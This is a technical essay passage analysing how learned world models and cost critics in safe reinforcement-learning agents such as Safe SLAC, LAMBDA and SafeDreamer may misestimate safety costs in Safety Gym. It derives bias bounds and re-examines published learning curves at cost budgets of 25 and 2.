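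Bootstrapping is the name for training a critic partly on its own estimates, as Safe SLAC does. Wu and colleagues point out that it can build a small bias up into a large one, and a simple model gives the scale. If every update introduces a fresh shortfall of $b$ and the critic has settled, its total bias $B$ satisfies

$$B=-b+\gamma_c B,\qquad\text{so}\qquad B=-\frac{b}{1-\gamma_c}$$

With a cost discount of 0.995, the shortfall per decision grows 200-fold in the critic's estimate. An error of 0.01 per decision is hard to see in a single prediction, but it lowers the estimate by 2. The correct value for a policy at the standard budget is about 10.

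This calculation assumes that the shortfall is the same everywhere along the route and that it keeps recurring. In the simplest setting, where the critic stores one value per state, training for long enough on a fixed policy would make it converge to the correct values. Selection can make the shortfall recur, because each policy update shifts behaviour towards actions with low estimates, and the critic then learns from those actions. By the same formula, a cost model that is 0.01 too high per decision raises the critic's estimate by 2.

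Wu and colleagues argue that learning from stored data worsens underestimation, because the data come from older policies and the critic must estimate the cost of actions those policies seldom took. This applies directly to Safe SLAC. LAMBDA and SafeDreamer's background-planning variant train their critics on imagined behaviour of the current policy, which avoids this mismatch but makes the critics depend on the world model's accuracy.

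### Rare violations

At the standard budget, about 2.5% of steps are violations, and at tighter budgets the share is far smaller. The usual loss for a classifier is lowest when its output equals the true probability of a violation given the latent state, so with enough data its predictions average 2.5% if 2.5% of steps are violations. The rarity of violations therefore doesn't, on its own, bias the classifier towards "safe".

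A world model can underestimate cost when its latent state omits information that distinguishes dangerous situations from safe ones. Suppose 100 equally common situations produce the same latent state, and one of them leads to a violation half the time. The best possible prediction is then 0.5% for all 100, which is correct on average but 100 times too low in the dangerous situation and slightly too high in the other 99. If the dangerous situation offers a shortcut to the goal, a policy trained on these predictions will visit it more often. The predictions will then be too low on average as well, until the model is trained on the new violations.

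Too few examples can have a similar effect. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy warn that safety filters that use a latent world model to prevent dangerous actions may miss new hazards and even fail to prevent known ones, because they confidently classify risky but unfamiliar situations as safe. A network could classify unfamiliar situations as unsafe instead, but it is more likely to default to safe if nearly everything in its training data was safe. LAMBDA gives extra weight to unsafe steps, which works against this tendency.

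### Errors that build up over a rollout

A cost model can assign the correct cost to every latent state and still give the wrong total if the world model predicts that the robot will miss a hazard it actually hits. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (Shmueli and Shperberg, 2026) derives an exact formula that separates the cost model's errors from the world model's. The formula was developed for CA-MAMBA, an agent that trains a team of policies on imagined reward and cost, but it also holds for a single policy.

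The formula compares real and imagined cost for the same policy, starting states, discount and horizon $H$, with bounded costs. Let $\nu_t$ be the distribution of latent states and actions at step $t$ in the real system, $P$ the real distribution of the next latent state, $\hat P$ the world model's prediction of it, and $\hat V_k$ the cost that the world model predicts over $k$ steps. Then

$$J_c-\hat J_c=\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^t\big(B_c(t)+\gamma B_V(t)\big)$$

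$$B_c(t)=\mathbb{E}_{\nu_t}[c_t-\hat c_t],\qquad B_V(t)=\mathbb{E}_{\nu_t}\Big[\big(\mathbb{E}_{P}-\mathbb{E}_{\hat P}\big)\,\hat V_{H-t-1}\Big]$$

A positive total means the learned cost is below the true cost. $B_c$ is the cost-prediction bias. $B_V$ is the transition bias, which counts an error in the robot's predicted next state only to the extent that it changes the predicted cost from that state on.

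The derivation follows the real robot and asks at each step how far the world model's forecast was off. The forecast $\hat V_{H-t}$ should equal the cost of this step plus the discounted forecast from the next state. Adding up the discrepancies,

$$\mathbb{E}\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^t\big[c_t+\gamma\hat V_{H-t-1}(x_{t+1})-\hat V_{H-t}(x_t)\big]$$

nearly all the forecasts cancel in pairs, because each appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Only the real cost minus the initial forecast survives, which is $J_c-\hat J_c$. Each bracket, meanwhile, splits into one error about the current cost and one about the next state.

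Both biases are averages over states that the real system visits, so errors of opposite sign can cancel. Suppose a robot passes a hazard once in a 15-step rollout and has a 40% chance of hitting it, while the world model predicts 10%. The transition bias is about $+0.3$. If the cost model also outputs 0.02 on each step of clear floor, where the true cost is zero, its bias adds up to about $-0.3$, and the two biases roughly cancel. A new policy that passes three hazards in the same time would triple the transition bias and leave the cost model's bias about the same, so an accurate total for one policy does not guarantee an accurate total for another.

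For agents that add a critic's estimate of later costs to the rollout, Shmueli and Shperberg include one more term in the formula to account for bootstrapping. This term is the critic's bias at the state where the rollout ends.

They also turn the formula into a safety margin. Let $\epsilon_c$ bound the cost-prediction bias and $\epsilon_P$ the average transition error, measured as the largest difference in the probability that the two distributions give to any event. For costs between 0 and 1, a discount of 0.99 and 14 imagined steps, the real cost can exceed the imagined cost by at most

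$$13.1\,\epsilon_c+83.2\,\epsilon_P$$

Transition errors weigh more because an error at one step can affect all the remaining steps. With SafeDreamer's 15 steps and discount of 0.997, the coefficient would be about 102 for transition error and 14.7 for cost error. On the stricter reading of the test, its planner allows plans a cost of up to 0.03. In the worst case, a transition error of 0.0003 would be enough to make a plan with twice that true cost appear to pass.

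Zanger, Daaboul and Zöllner (2021), in *Safe Continuous Control with Constrained Model-Based Policy Optimization*, had earlier studied what happens when the policy changes. Their agent calculates cost from the predicted state with a known cost function, which removes the cost-prediction bias and leaves only transition errors. Given the cost of the current policy, they bound how far the real cost of a new policy can depart from the cost predicted for it. The bound is proportional to

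$$\epsilon_\pi\epsilon_m+\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\big(\epsilon_\pi^2+2\epsilon_\pi\epsilon_m\big)$$

where $\epsilon_\pi$ is the largest change in the policy and $\epsilon_m$ the largest transition error. If the policy stays the same, the expression is zero however bad the world model is, because the agent already knows what that policy costs. The uncertainty grows as optimisation moves the policy away from behaviour that the agent has tried, which is a formal version of the worry about planning pressure.

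### Why a uniform error in scale can be harmless

If CA-MAMBA predicted every cost at half its true value, the policy update would be unaffected once the critic had adapted to the new scale. The agent converts its cost predictions into advantages, which measure how much more cost an action leads to than the critic predicted. It then standardises the advantages by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation, which cancels the halving. The multiplier doesn't depend on predicted cost, because CA-MAMBA, like Safe SLAC, sets it from the measured cost of real episodes.

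In Safe SLAC, where the multiplier has to double to make up for the error, the correction isn't free. Rearranging the multiplier's update rule shows that, as long as $\lambda$ never hits its floor of zero,

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}(C_k-d)=\frac{\lambda_K-\lambda_0}{\eta}$$

where $C_k$ is the measured cost of episode $k$. If $\lambda$ starts near zero, doubling the value it must reach doubles the net number of violations above budget along the way. The error in scale leaves the final policy unchanged but makes training more dangerous.

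Neither argument covers errors that differ between states or actions. Shmueli and Shperberg give a one-step example in which the cost model can't detect the unsafe action at all. The multiplier then grows without limit while the policy stays unsafe.

### A low number from a perfect critic

The figure of about 10 given earlier, for a perfect critic and a measured cost of 25 spread evenly over the episode, ignores the end of the episode. With Safe SLAC's cost discount of 0.995 and two simulator steps per action, an episode has 500 decisions, and the correct output at the start is slightly lower:

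$$0.05\times\frac{1-0.995^{500}}{1-0.995}\approx 9.2$$

The critic's correct output falls to 7.1 halfway through the episode and averages about 6.3 overall. If training instead treats the time limit as an interruption and keeps estimating cost beyond it, the correct output is 10 throughout.

The timing of violations matters even more. The critic's correct output at the start of the episode is about 24 if all 25 violations occur in the first 25 steps, but about 2 if they all occur in the last 25. Converting a critic's output into an episode cost therefore requires knowing when the violations occur.

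If violations are spread evenly over an episode, a designer could instead convert the budget to a discounted value, 9.2, and compare the critic's estimate at the start of the episode with that. Yarden As and colleagues describe no such conversion for LAMBDA. If the released code has none either, improving the cost model or critic would not correct the mismatch.

Discounting can also change which behaviour looks safer, and rescaling the budget won't fix this. Hogewind and colleagues define Safe SLAC's constraint on undiscounted cost but train its critic on discounted cost. Ten immediate violations count as 10 for the critic, while 20 violations that begin 200 decisions later count as at most 7.3. Training would favour the second option, although it uses twice as much of the budget.

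### When a world model reverses the order of policies

An agent can tolerate inaccurate costs if they leave its policies in the right order. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) concerns the opposite case. In its terms, two transition models are exploitable if there are policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

$$J_{P}(\pi)>J_{P}(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_{\hat P}(\pi')>J_{\hat P}(\pi)$$

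where $J$ is the expected discounted reward under each model. Optimising in the learned model can then mean choosing the policy that is really worse.

The central theorem covers environments with finitely many states and actions, where every state is reachable. The set of policies must contain an open subset, meaning that it includes some policy and all policies with sufficiently close action probabilities. Under these conditions, any two nontrivial transition models that order the policies differently are exploitable. A transition model is trivial if it assigns every policy the same value.

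The proof compares the directions in which a small change to the policy raises value most under each model. If the two directions differ anywhere, some change improves the policy under one model and worsens it under the other, which produces a reversal. If they agree everywhere, the two models order all policies the same way. The theorem therefore rules out a learned model that treats some policies of different true value as equal but never reverses the order of any two.

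Restricting the agent to good policies doesn't help, since the result also holds for the set of all policies within any fixed distance of the best. It holds for nearly deterministic policies too. The theorem doesn't cover a planner that compares 500 fixed plans, because its options are finite, but a counterexample in the same work shows that limiting the agent to a finite set of policies doesn't protect it in general either.

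Treating cost as negative reward gives the same result for cost, so for some pair of policies the model will predict a lower cost for the one whose true cost is higher. This doesn't prove that the model underestimates cost, because the reversal could come from overestimating the cost of the better policy instead of underestimating the cost of the worse one. A model can also underestimate cost without reversing any policies, for example by halving every cost. The theorem shows only that a reversal exists. It may be tiny, and training may never encounter it.

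The theorem does not yet cover Safety Gym's continuous states and actions, or the partial observability that comes with camera input. It also doesn't cover error from the learned cost model. Still, a neural network seems very unlikely to rank all possible policies in exactly their true order, so what matters in practice is how large the reversals can get.

A second theorem limits them. It guarantees that no reversal exceeds $\varepsilon$ under both models if the effective horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$ is short enough for the largest transition error $\delta$. For $\varepsilon=1$, equivalent to one immediate violation, and costs between 0 and 1 per decision, the condition simplifies to

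$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\;\le\;1+\frac{1}{\sqrt{\delta}}$$

A discount of 0.995 gives an effective horizon of 200, so the guarantee requires the world model's transition error to be below 0.000025 for every state and action. With an effective horizon of 15, an error of 0.005 would be acceptable. For a given error, the guarantee cannot be extended to a longer horizon, but this limit is based on the worst possible pair of models, and a typical learned model may do far better.

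### The size and sign of the bias

None of these results predicts how far off a given agent's estimates will be. Shmueli and Shperberg tried to calculate their safety margin from training data but could not bound the transition error below 1, the largest value it can take. Any error above 0.16 makes the margin useless, because the margin then exceeds the largest gap any model could produce. So they measured the gap instead and found that imagined cost was too low in nearly all their runs.

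Timor and colleagues derived a related bound for deterministic environments and tested it on 525 simple simulated cases. The bound held in every case, but in the median case it was about 65 times larger than the real gap. It also assumes that reward changes smoothly with the state, whereas cost in Safety Gym jumps from 0 to 1 at the edge of a hazard.

Such bounds limit the size of an error but not its direction. Selection pushes the estimate down, but a cost model that outputs a probability can only overestimate when the true cost is zero, as it is on nearly all steps of a safe policy. For example, a model that outputs 0.01 on safe steps and 0.6 on violations would predict a total of 24.75 for a 1,000-step episode with 25 violations, because the safe steps contribute an excess of 9.75 and the violations a shortfall of 10. With 50 violations, it would predict 39.5, an underestimate of about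 a fifth. With 2 violations, it would predict about 11, more than five times the true total.

The numbers are invented, but the pattern should be common wherever a cost model predicts small positive costs in safe states and misses some violations. The same model would then underestimate the cost of policies with many violations and overestimate the cost of policies with few. In this example, the crossover is at about 24 violations per episode, close to the standard budget of 25.

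## What the published learning curves show at loose and tight budgets

Researchers have tested LAMBDA and Safe SLAC at the standard cost budget of 25 and at a much tighter budget of 2, in experiments that also differed in many other ways. At 25, LAMBDA finished within budget on all six SG6 tasks and Safe SLAC on nearly all of them. At 2, neither agent matched SafeDreamer's almost zero cost, a gap that Huang and colleagues attribute to inaccurate world models.

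### LAMBDA at a budget of 25

As et al. trained LAMBDA with five random seeds per task, for one million steps on PointGoal1, PointGoal2 and CarGoal1 and two million on the other tasks. They measured final reward and cost over ten evaluation episodes with learning turned off. The last column of the table is an estimate of training cost for PPO, a standard algorithm run here without a constraint. The estimate is LAMBDA's training cost divided by the published ratio of that cost to PPO's.

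| Task | Final reward | Final cost per episode | Training cost per 1,000 steps | Total training cost | PPO's training cost per 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 18.8 | 11.2 | 34 | 34,000 | 70 |
| PointGoal2 | 13.3 | 9.1 | 43 | 43,000 | 188 |
| CarGoal1 | 16.7 | 23.1 | 36 | 36,000 | 51 |
| PointPush1 | 0.3 | 21.4 | 17 | 34,000 | 55 |
| PointButton1 | 5.4 | 21.7 | 38 | 76,000 | 126 |
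| DoggoGoal1 | 5.9 | 11.4 | 46 | 92,000 | 60 |

All six final costs are below 25, which is good evidence against harmful underestimation in the final policies. The evidence is stronger for LAMBDA than it would be for Safe SLAC, because LAMBDA sets its multiplier from imagined rather than measured cost.

On some tasks the margin even suggests that LAMBDA overestimated cost. If imagined cost had stayed below the budget of 25, the penalty would have disappeared, and measured cost in PointGoal2 should have risen far above 25, yet it was 9.1. The simplest explanation is that imagined cost stayed near 25, about 2.7 times the measured cost, on whatever scale the code compares with the budget. The same reasoning gives a factor of about 2.2 for PointGoal1 and DoggoGoal1, but only 1.1 for CarGoal1. Pessimism, the extra weight on unsafe steps, or a mismatch of units could cause this. The multiplier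 may also have risen early in training and not yet come down.

Hogewind and colleagues also attribute LAMBDA's unused budget to its pessimism and argue that a less cautious agent could earn more reward within the same limit.

The margins on CarGoal1, PointPush1 and PointButton1 are too small to support much of a conclusion, and they seem to rest on less data than five seeds would provide. Every episode's cost is a whole number, so an average over ten episodes is a multiple of 0.1, and all six published costs are multiples of 0.1. An average over all five seeds, or 50 episodes, would be a multiple of 0.02, and the averages for all six tasks would also be multiples of 0.1 only about once in 15,000 times. Unless As and colleagues rounded the costs, each score probably comes from a single seed or from the median seed.

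If the cost of individual episodes had a standard deviation of 25, a ten-episode average would have a standard error of about 8, and the median of five such averages would have a standard error of about 4. The margins on these three tasks are only 1.9, 3.6 and 3.3. A median would also hide one or two seeds that ended well over budget.

### How the normalised score hides the margin

Papers on these agents often summarise cost with a normalised score that Ray and colleagues proposed:

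$$\bar J_c=\frac{\max(0,\;\hat J_c-d)}{\max(10^{-6},\;\hat J_c^{\text{PPO}}-d)}$$

Here $\hat J_c$ is the agent's measured cost per episode, $\hat J_c^{\text{PPO}}$ is that of unconstrained PPO, and $d$ is the budget. The score is zero for any agent within budget, including a robot that never moves, so LAMBDA gets 0 on all six tasks. It gets the same score on CarGoal1, where it used 92% of its budget, as on PointGoal2, where it used 36%.

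Clipping makes sense for ranking agents because it stops a very safe result on one task from cancelling an unsafe result on another. But it also hides excessive caution, which might come from overestimating cost. The score therefore provides evidence about cost estimates only when agents exceed the budget, which might come from underestimating cost.

### Training-time cost against final cost

A training cost rate of 0.034 per step means an average cost of 34 per 1,000-step episode. LAMBDA's training cost averaged more than 25 per episode on five of the six tasks, all except PointPush1. The rates cover all of training, including the early episodes, when the agent had barely learned to recognize hazards.

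Early exploration could account for all of the excess. As a rough illustration, suppose LAMBDA behaved like unconstrained PPO at first and then switched abruptly to its final policy. The unsafe phase would have to last about 19% of training on PointGoal2, 39% on PointGoal1 and 72% on DoggoGoal1 to reproduce the published averages. The real decline in cost was presumably gradual, but the DoggoGoal1 figure is high enough to suggest that LAMBDA was slow to become safe there.

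PointPush1 is odd because LAMBDA's final cost of 21.4 was higher than its training average of 17. The agent also earned almost no reward, so it was running into hazards without getting the box to the goal. When As and colleagues made the box partly transparent so that it no longer blocked the robot's view, LAMBDA solved the task safely.

High training cost is weak evidence of whether the cost model overestimates or underestimates cost, since an untrained network can be wrong either way. Comparing cost rates between agents can also mislead when they train for different lengths of time. On PointGoal1, TRPO-Lagrangian, which has no world model, had a training cost rate of about 29 per 1,000 steps, compared with 34 for LAMBDA. But it trained for ten million steps instead of one million, so it accumulated about 285,000 violations, compared with LAMBDA's 34,000. LAMBDA's rate is higher largely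 because early exploration takes up more of a short training run.

### Safe SLAC at a budget of 25

Hogewind and colleagues evaluated Safe SLAC on the same six tasks with three seeds, also using ten episodes per evaluation, and reported the scores as graphs. The agent ended within budget on nearly all of the tasks. It earned more reward than LAMBDA on PointGoal1 and CarGoal1. It also overtook LAMBDA on PointGoal2, but needed about 40% more experience to catch up. Like LAMBDA, it was safe on PointPush1 but made little progress with the box.

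DoggoGoal1 was the exception. Safe SLAC earned far more reward there than any other agent, but its cost stayed slightly above 25 until Hogewind and colleagues raised the multiplier's learning rate from $2\times10^{-6}$ to $6\times10^{-6}$.

At the original learning rate, the multiplier would rise slowly. If it changes once per episode, raising it by 0.1 takes a net $0.1/(2\times10^{-6})=50{,}000$ violations above budget. To reach that total in the 2,000 episodes of a two-million-step run, the agent would have to average 25 violations per episode above budget, or twice the budget overall. Tripling the learning rate cuts the required excess to about 8 per episode. By this estimate, Safe SLAC could overshoot the budget on DoggoGoal1 even with a perfect critic.

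However, at the rate of $2\times10^{-4}$ in the paper's list of settings, the same increase of 0.1 would take only 500 excess violations, or about one for every four episodes, so it would be much harder to blame a lasting overshoot on a slow multiplier. The pseudocode places the update inside the loop over environment steps, which would make the multiplier adjust even faster. The slow multiplier is the better explanation if the main text is right, but an inaccurate critic becomes a serious candidate again if the list of settings is right.

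A variant of Safe SLAC may make the opposite error, overestimating cost. In *Distributional Safety Critic for Stochastic Latent Actor-Critic*, Miranda and Bernardino replaced the cost critic with one that predicts the whole distribution of future cost. They tested the variant on four SG6 tasks with three seeds. It stayed within budget on PointGoal1, CarGoal1 and DoggoGoal1, but its reward on DoggoGoal1 was far below LAMBDA's. On PointGoal2 it earned almost no reward and went slightly over budget. Miranda and Bernardino suspect that the critic overestimates cost on the harder tasks, so that the penalty outweighs the reward.

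Miranda and Bernardino hypothesise that the critic overestimates cost, but they report no comparison of predicted and measured cost. Overestimation would fit the DoggoGoal1 result. However, it should make an agent too cautious, and on PointGoal2 the agent was not cautious enough. Its normalised cost of 0.045 corresponds to roughly 32 violations per episode, if PPO's final cost was close to its training average. A critic that ranks actions badly would explain low reward together with excess cost better than one that simply overestimates cost.

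### The re-run at a budget of 2

Huang and colleagues re-ran LAMBDA and Safe SLAC with a budget of 2 on five camera tasks from Safety-Gymnasium: PointGoal1, PointGoal2, PointPush1, PointButton1 and CarGoal1. After two million steps, SafeDreamer's background-planning variant had about the same reward as LAMBDA and 94.3% lower cost. They write that agents such as Safe SLAC can't reduce cost below a certain level because their world models are inaccurate. Elsewhere they similarly attribute LAMBDA's failure to reach nearly zero cost to errors in modelling the agent's present or future safety.

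A 94.3% reduction means that LAMBDA's cost was about 17.5 times SafeDreamer's, but it doesn't show how high either cost was. In the original experiments, with a budget of 25, LAMBDA's cost averaged 17.3 on the same five tasks. If SafeDreamer's cost in the re-run was about 1, then LAMBDA's was about the same as in the original experiments, where the budget was more than twelve times as large. LAMBDA would then have hardly responded to the tighter budget, which would suggest a weak penalty at least as much as a limit on what its world model can represent.

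The 94.3% figure might also not refer to raw cost. Huang and colleagues normalised their scores following Ray and colleagues, and if they subtracted the budget of 2 first, the figure is the reduction in cost above that budget. For example, if LAMBDA's cost were 20, SafeDreamer's would be about 3, an 85% reduction in raw cost.

Safe SLAC generates no imagined rollouts, so world-model error also can't build up over them. A poor world model could still produce latent states that leave out a hazard.

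### Settings carried over from the looser budget

The re-run kept many settings that the original teams had chosen for a budget of 25, and changed some others.

| Setting | Original experiments | Re-run |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | 25 | 2 |
| Benchmark | Safety Gym | Safety-Gymnasium |
| Camera view | Front | Front and rear |
| Simulator steps per action | 2 | 4 |
| Safe SLAC's stored sequences | 10 decisions | 15 decisions |
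| Safe SLAC's multiplier learning rate | $2\times10^{-6}$ in the text, $2\times10^{-4}$ in the settings | $2\times10^{-4}$ |
| LAMBDA's initial multiplier | $10^{-6}$ | $10^{-6}$ |
| LAMBDA's initial penalty coefficient | $5\times10^{-9}$ | $5\times10^{-9}$ |
| Cost discount, both agents | 0.995 | 0.995 |

The cameras are unlikely to explain the older agents' costs. A rear view should make it easier to avoid reversing into a hazard, and Huang and colleagues state that all their experiments used identical settings. The longer sequences should also help Safe SLAC by giving its critic more context. The change of benchmark affected SafeDreamer as well as the agents it was compared with.

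Doubling the number of steps per action is a more plausible problem. One decision that keeps the robot inside a hazard can now incur a cost of 4, twice the budget for the whole episode, and the robot can correct its course only half as often. The change also doubles the cost critic's effective horizon, from 400 simulator steps to 800, because the discount per decision stayed the same. Huang and colleagues made the change because they found it helped LAMBDA and SafeDreamer, but they don't say that it helped Safe SLAC. SafeDreamer still reached almost zero cost with four steps per action, so this setting doesn't rule out safe behaviour.

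LAMBDA's penalty settings are the weakest part of the comparison. For applying LAMBDA to other safety tasks, As and colleagues recommend first tuning the initial multiplier, the penalty coefficient and the coefficient's growth rate, and then adjusting the cost discount. Huang and colleagues list the original values for all four. SafeDreamer's background-planning variant, which uses the same type of penalty, starts with a multiplier of 0.01, ten thousand times LAMBDA's. It also adds up its cost estimates over the rollout, which strengthens the penalty. Some of SafeDreamer's advantage may therefore come from a penalty better suited to a budget of 2.

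Safe SLAC's multiplier learning rate is harder to judge. If Hogewind and colleagues used $2\times10^{-6}$, the re-run raised it a hundredfold. That should help the agent respond to a tight budget, but they found their procedure stable only when the learning rate was low enough. If they used $2\times10^{-4}$, the re-run left it unchanged.

A tight budget can also hurt an agent that has no world model. *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (2025) compares several safe agents that receive sensor readings. PPO-Lagrangian did worse on both safety and reward with a budget of 2 than with a budget of 25, and at the tighter budget it was the worst of the agents compared. Huang and colleagues say that methods of this type struggle at low budgets, and in their case blame the critic. So the older agents' trouble at a budget of 2 isn't by itself evidence that their world models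 are at fault.

Even a perfect model of the environment does not guarantee low cost. Huang and colleagues also tested a planner that used the real simulator instead of a learned model, and it still struggled to stay safe on PointButton1. They attribute this to its short planning horizon and the lack of a cost critic.

The best support for this claim is that changes to SafeDreamer's world model affected how far its cost fell. This makes it plausible that a better world model would also help LAMBDA and Safe SLAC, but it doesn't show that their world models kept their cost up in the re-run. A fair test would first tune both agents for a budget of 2.

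### Other comparisons

In *PIGDreamer*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran the two older agents, LAMBDA and Safe SLAC, for four million steps, twice as long, with three runs per task. Their agent, PIGDreamer, extends SafeDreamer by giving its critics and predictors extra information from the simulator during training. LAMBDA matched PIGDreamer's reward overall but failed to stay safe, and it never learned a useful policy for PointButton1. Safe SLAC had considerable violations and failed on PointPush1 and on a task with a racing car.

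These results make it less likely that the older agents simply needed more time. But Safe SLAC again had a budget of 2 and the same changes as in SafeDreamer's re-run, so the results aren't an independent check on the settings. The two papers also share an author, Chunhe Xia.

Huang, Wang and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to expect underestimation. They prove that the best achievable value is at least as high when the critic sees the true state $s$ as when it has only a belief $b$, a probability distribution over possible states. In a one-step problem, with $Q(s,a)$ for the value of an action, the inequality is

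$$\sum_s b(s)\max_a Q(s,a)\;\ge\;\max_a\sum_s b(s)\,Q(s,a)$$

The same inequality, applied to cost, doesn't support their conclusion that agents without the extra information tend to underestimate future risk, because it compares two different policies. The left side allows a different action in each state, while the right side must use one action for all of them. For a single policy that acts on the belief, a correct critic gives the same expected cost with or without the extra information. An agent that minimizes cost would also take a minimum instead of a maximum, which reverses the inequality. Partial observability may well cause agents to underestimate cost in practice, but this theorem isn't evidence that it does.

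*State-Wise Safe Reinforcement Learning with Pixel Observations* (Zhan, Wang and colleagues, 2023) returns to the original SG6 tasks. Its agent learns a function that separates safe latent states from unsafe ones and penalises the policy for moving towards unsafe states. It had lower final cost than LAMBDA and Safe SLAC on all six tasks, and lower training cost on every task except PointGoal2. The comparison is uneven because the older agents are trained only to keep cost below 25, while this one is trained to avoid every violation.

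The result is more useful as a test of the supposed cost floor. The agent uses the same general type of world model as LAMBDA and sees only a single front camera view, yet it reached lower costs than LAMBDA's published ones with the same amount of training. LAMBDA's published costs therefore aren't the lowest that such a model allows. Zhan and colleagues still expect some violations, which they attribute to the limited view and errors in telling safe images from unsafe ones.

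An agent can also keep its cost low by doing very little. In *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning*, SafeDreamer made no progress on DoggoGoal1 or on a similar task with another legged robot, although agents without a world model did learn there. A near-zero cost on such a task would be weak evidence that the agent can predict the cost of moving around.

### What a plateau reveals about the estimate

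A flat cost curve above the budget means something different for each agent. In Safe SLAC, the multiplier keeps rising as long as measured cost is above the budget. If cost stays at 10 with a budget of 2, a learning rate of $2\times10^{-4}$ raises the multiplier by 3.2 over 2,000 episodes, from a starting value of 0.02. If cost hasn't moved by then, either the critic probably can't tell which actions lead to violations or the agent can't find a safer way to do the task. Too small a penalty is an unlikely cause. The critic's average estimate could still be too low, too high or exactly right. With a learning rate of $2\times10^{-6}$, the multiplier would rise by only 0.03, and a plateau could mean that the penalty is still too small.

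LAMBDA's multiplier follows imagined cost, so knowing how the multiplier changes would help in interpreting the plateau. If the multiplier has stopped rising while measured cost is over budget, imagined cost is at or below the budget, and the agent is underestimating cost on the scale it uses. If the multiplier is still rising, imagined cost is also over budget, but the penalty is too weak to correct the excess. The published learning curves plot reward and cost but not the multiplier, so they can't distinguish these two cases.

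A uniform error in scale, such as a uniform mismatch of units, can't explain why LAMBDA met the loose budget of 25 but missed the tight budget of 2, unless the changed settings altered the error. If LAMBDA's imagined cost were a fixed multiple $k$ of the true cost, the true cost would settle at $25/k$ with the loose budget and $2/k$ with the tight one. LAMBDA finished below 25 with the loose budget, so $k$ would have to be greater than 1, and its cost with the tight budget should have been below 2.

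An error that does not shrink with the budget could explain it. If the cost model misses about 8 violations per episode whatever the policy does, that hardly matters at a budget of 25 but makes a budget of 2 unreachable. This is the most charitable version of Huang and colleagues' claim. LAMBDA had earlier reached a cost of 9.1 on PointGoal2 with only a front camera, so unless the new settings made the error larger, it adds no more than about 9 to the cost on that task.

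The claim also fits poorly with Huang and colleagues' reason for giving SafeDreamer a budget above zero, which was that its cost model made the opposite error and predicted small costs in safe states. A cost model could well make both errors, but measured cost reflects only their combined effect on behaviour.

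## Experiments that change one part of the agent

Changing one component of an agent and keeping the rest can sometimes distinguish a bad cost estimate from a weak penalty, which a cost curve alone can't do. The most direct statement about the three agents is about a version of Safe SLAC that its designers abandoned.

### Safe SLAC's critic-driven multiplier

Hogewind and colleagues first set the multiplier using the cost critic's average prediction over states from the replay buffer, the agent's store of past experience. The differences in the critic's predictions between actions guided the policy, while their overall level determined how heavily violations were penalized. The critic's bias kept the agent from learning safe policies, so they switched to using measured cost to set the multiplier.

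Before switching, Hogewind and colleagues unsuccessfully tried techniques that Fujimoto and colleagues had proposed in 2018 to address biased critics. The best known of these trains two critics and uses the lower estimate to counter overestimated reward. For cost, the agent would have to use the higher estimate, because using the lower one would make underestimation worse. Hogewind and colleagues don't say which version they tried. Their final algorithm has two reward critics but only one cost critic.

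They suspect three causes:

- The tasks hide much of the environment from the robot.
- The critic learns off-policy, from data that older policies collected.
- Each training target contains only one step of real cost, and the critic's own estimate supplies the rest.

No measurement separates the three, and none of them always pushes the estimate down. The third, the lag from the critic's slow updates, can push it either way. If every decision has the same cost and the critic fits its targets perfectly, then with Safe SLAC's settings the critic's slowly updated copy needs about $1/(0.005\times0.005)=40{,}000$ gradient steps to close 63% of the gap to the correct value, or 80 episodes at one gradient step per decision. A critic that starts near zero would therefore underestimate cost early in training. Once the policy became safer, the same lag would make the critic overestimate cost, because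 it would still reflect the more dangerous behaviour.

One other test is loosely relevant to the first suspected cause. On PointGoal2, Hogewind and colleagues compared a policy that acts on a short history with one whose latent state covers the whole episode. Both ended up safe, and the second earned more reward. The shorter memory therefore didn't make the policy unsafe there, although the test changed only the policy's input and not the critic's.

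Hogewind and colleagues don't report the size or direction of the bias. Underestimation is still the natural inference, because a critic that overestimates cost would raise the multiplier and normally make the agent overcautious, which isn't the failure they describe. However, the mismatch between a discounted prediction and an undiscounted budget could also look like underestimation.

The switch is better evidence of the type of error than of its sign. It changed only the signal for the multiplier, while the critic still guided the policy, and the agent finished within budget on nearly every task. The critic must therefore have ranked actions well enough to make the robot safer, so the error was probably in the overall level of its estimates. The paper has no learning curve for the abandoned version, so it's unclear how unsafe that version was.

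### Replacing LAMBDA's pessimism

As and colleagues compared LAMBDA with a "greedy" version that also samples five world models but averages the five simulated trajectories, whereas LAMBDA keeps the highest estimates. They report that LAMBDA found safer, better-performing policies and that the greedy version failed to solve PointButton1.

This comparison changes more than the cost estimate, because the greedy version also loses LAMBDA's optimism about reward. That loss could well explain the failure on PointButton1. Averaging trajectories also differs from averaging their costs. If one model predicts a collision and four predict a wide miss, the average path may miss the hazard. The predicted cost is then zero, while the average of the five costs is 0.2. If some models predict a path to the left of the hazard and others a path to the right, the average path may go straight through it.

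Even a clean comparison would not show whether the agent had underestimated cost, because raising any cost estimate makes the agent more cautious, even if the estimate was not too low. If the highest of five cost estimates is typically 1.5 times their average, a budget of 25 on the highest has the same effect as a budget of about 17 on the average. A better test would keep the optimism about reward, average the five cost estimates and plot that average against measured cost.

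As and colleagues also removed cost from the policy's loss. On PointGoal1, CarGoal1 and PointButton1, the full agent earned as much reward as this unsafe version and satisfied the constraint. LAMBDA's policy learns about cost only through imagined rollouts, so those rollouts must have contained enough information to steer the robot around hazards with little or no loss of reward. This is good evidence that the cost estimates were useful at a budget of 25, but it is little evidence of their absolute level.

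LAMBDA gives extra weight to unsafe steps, but As and colleagues report no version without that weight, so their results don't isolate its effect. SafeDreamer's ablations include a test of the same idea.

### SafeDreamer's budget, latent state and losses

Huang and colleagues varied four parts of SafeDreamer, mostly using BSRP-Lag, the variant that trains a policy in imagination and sets its multiplier from imagined cost.

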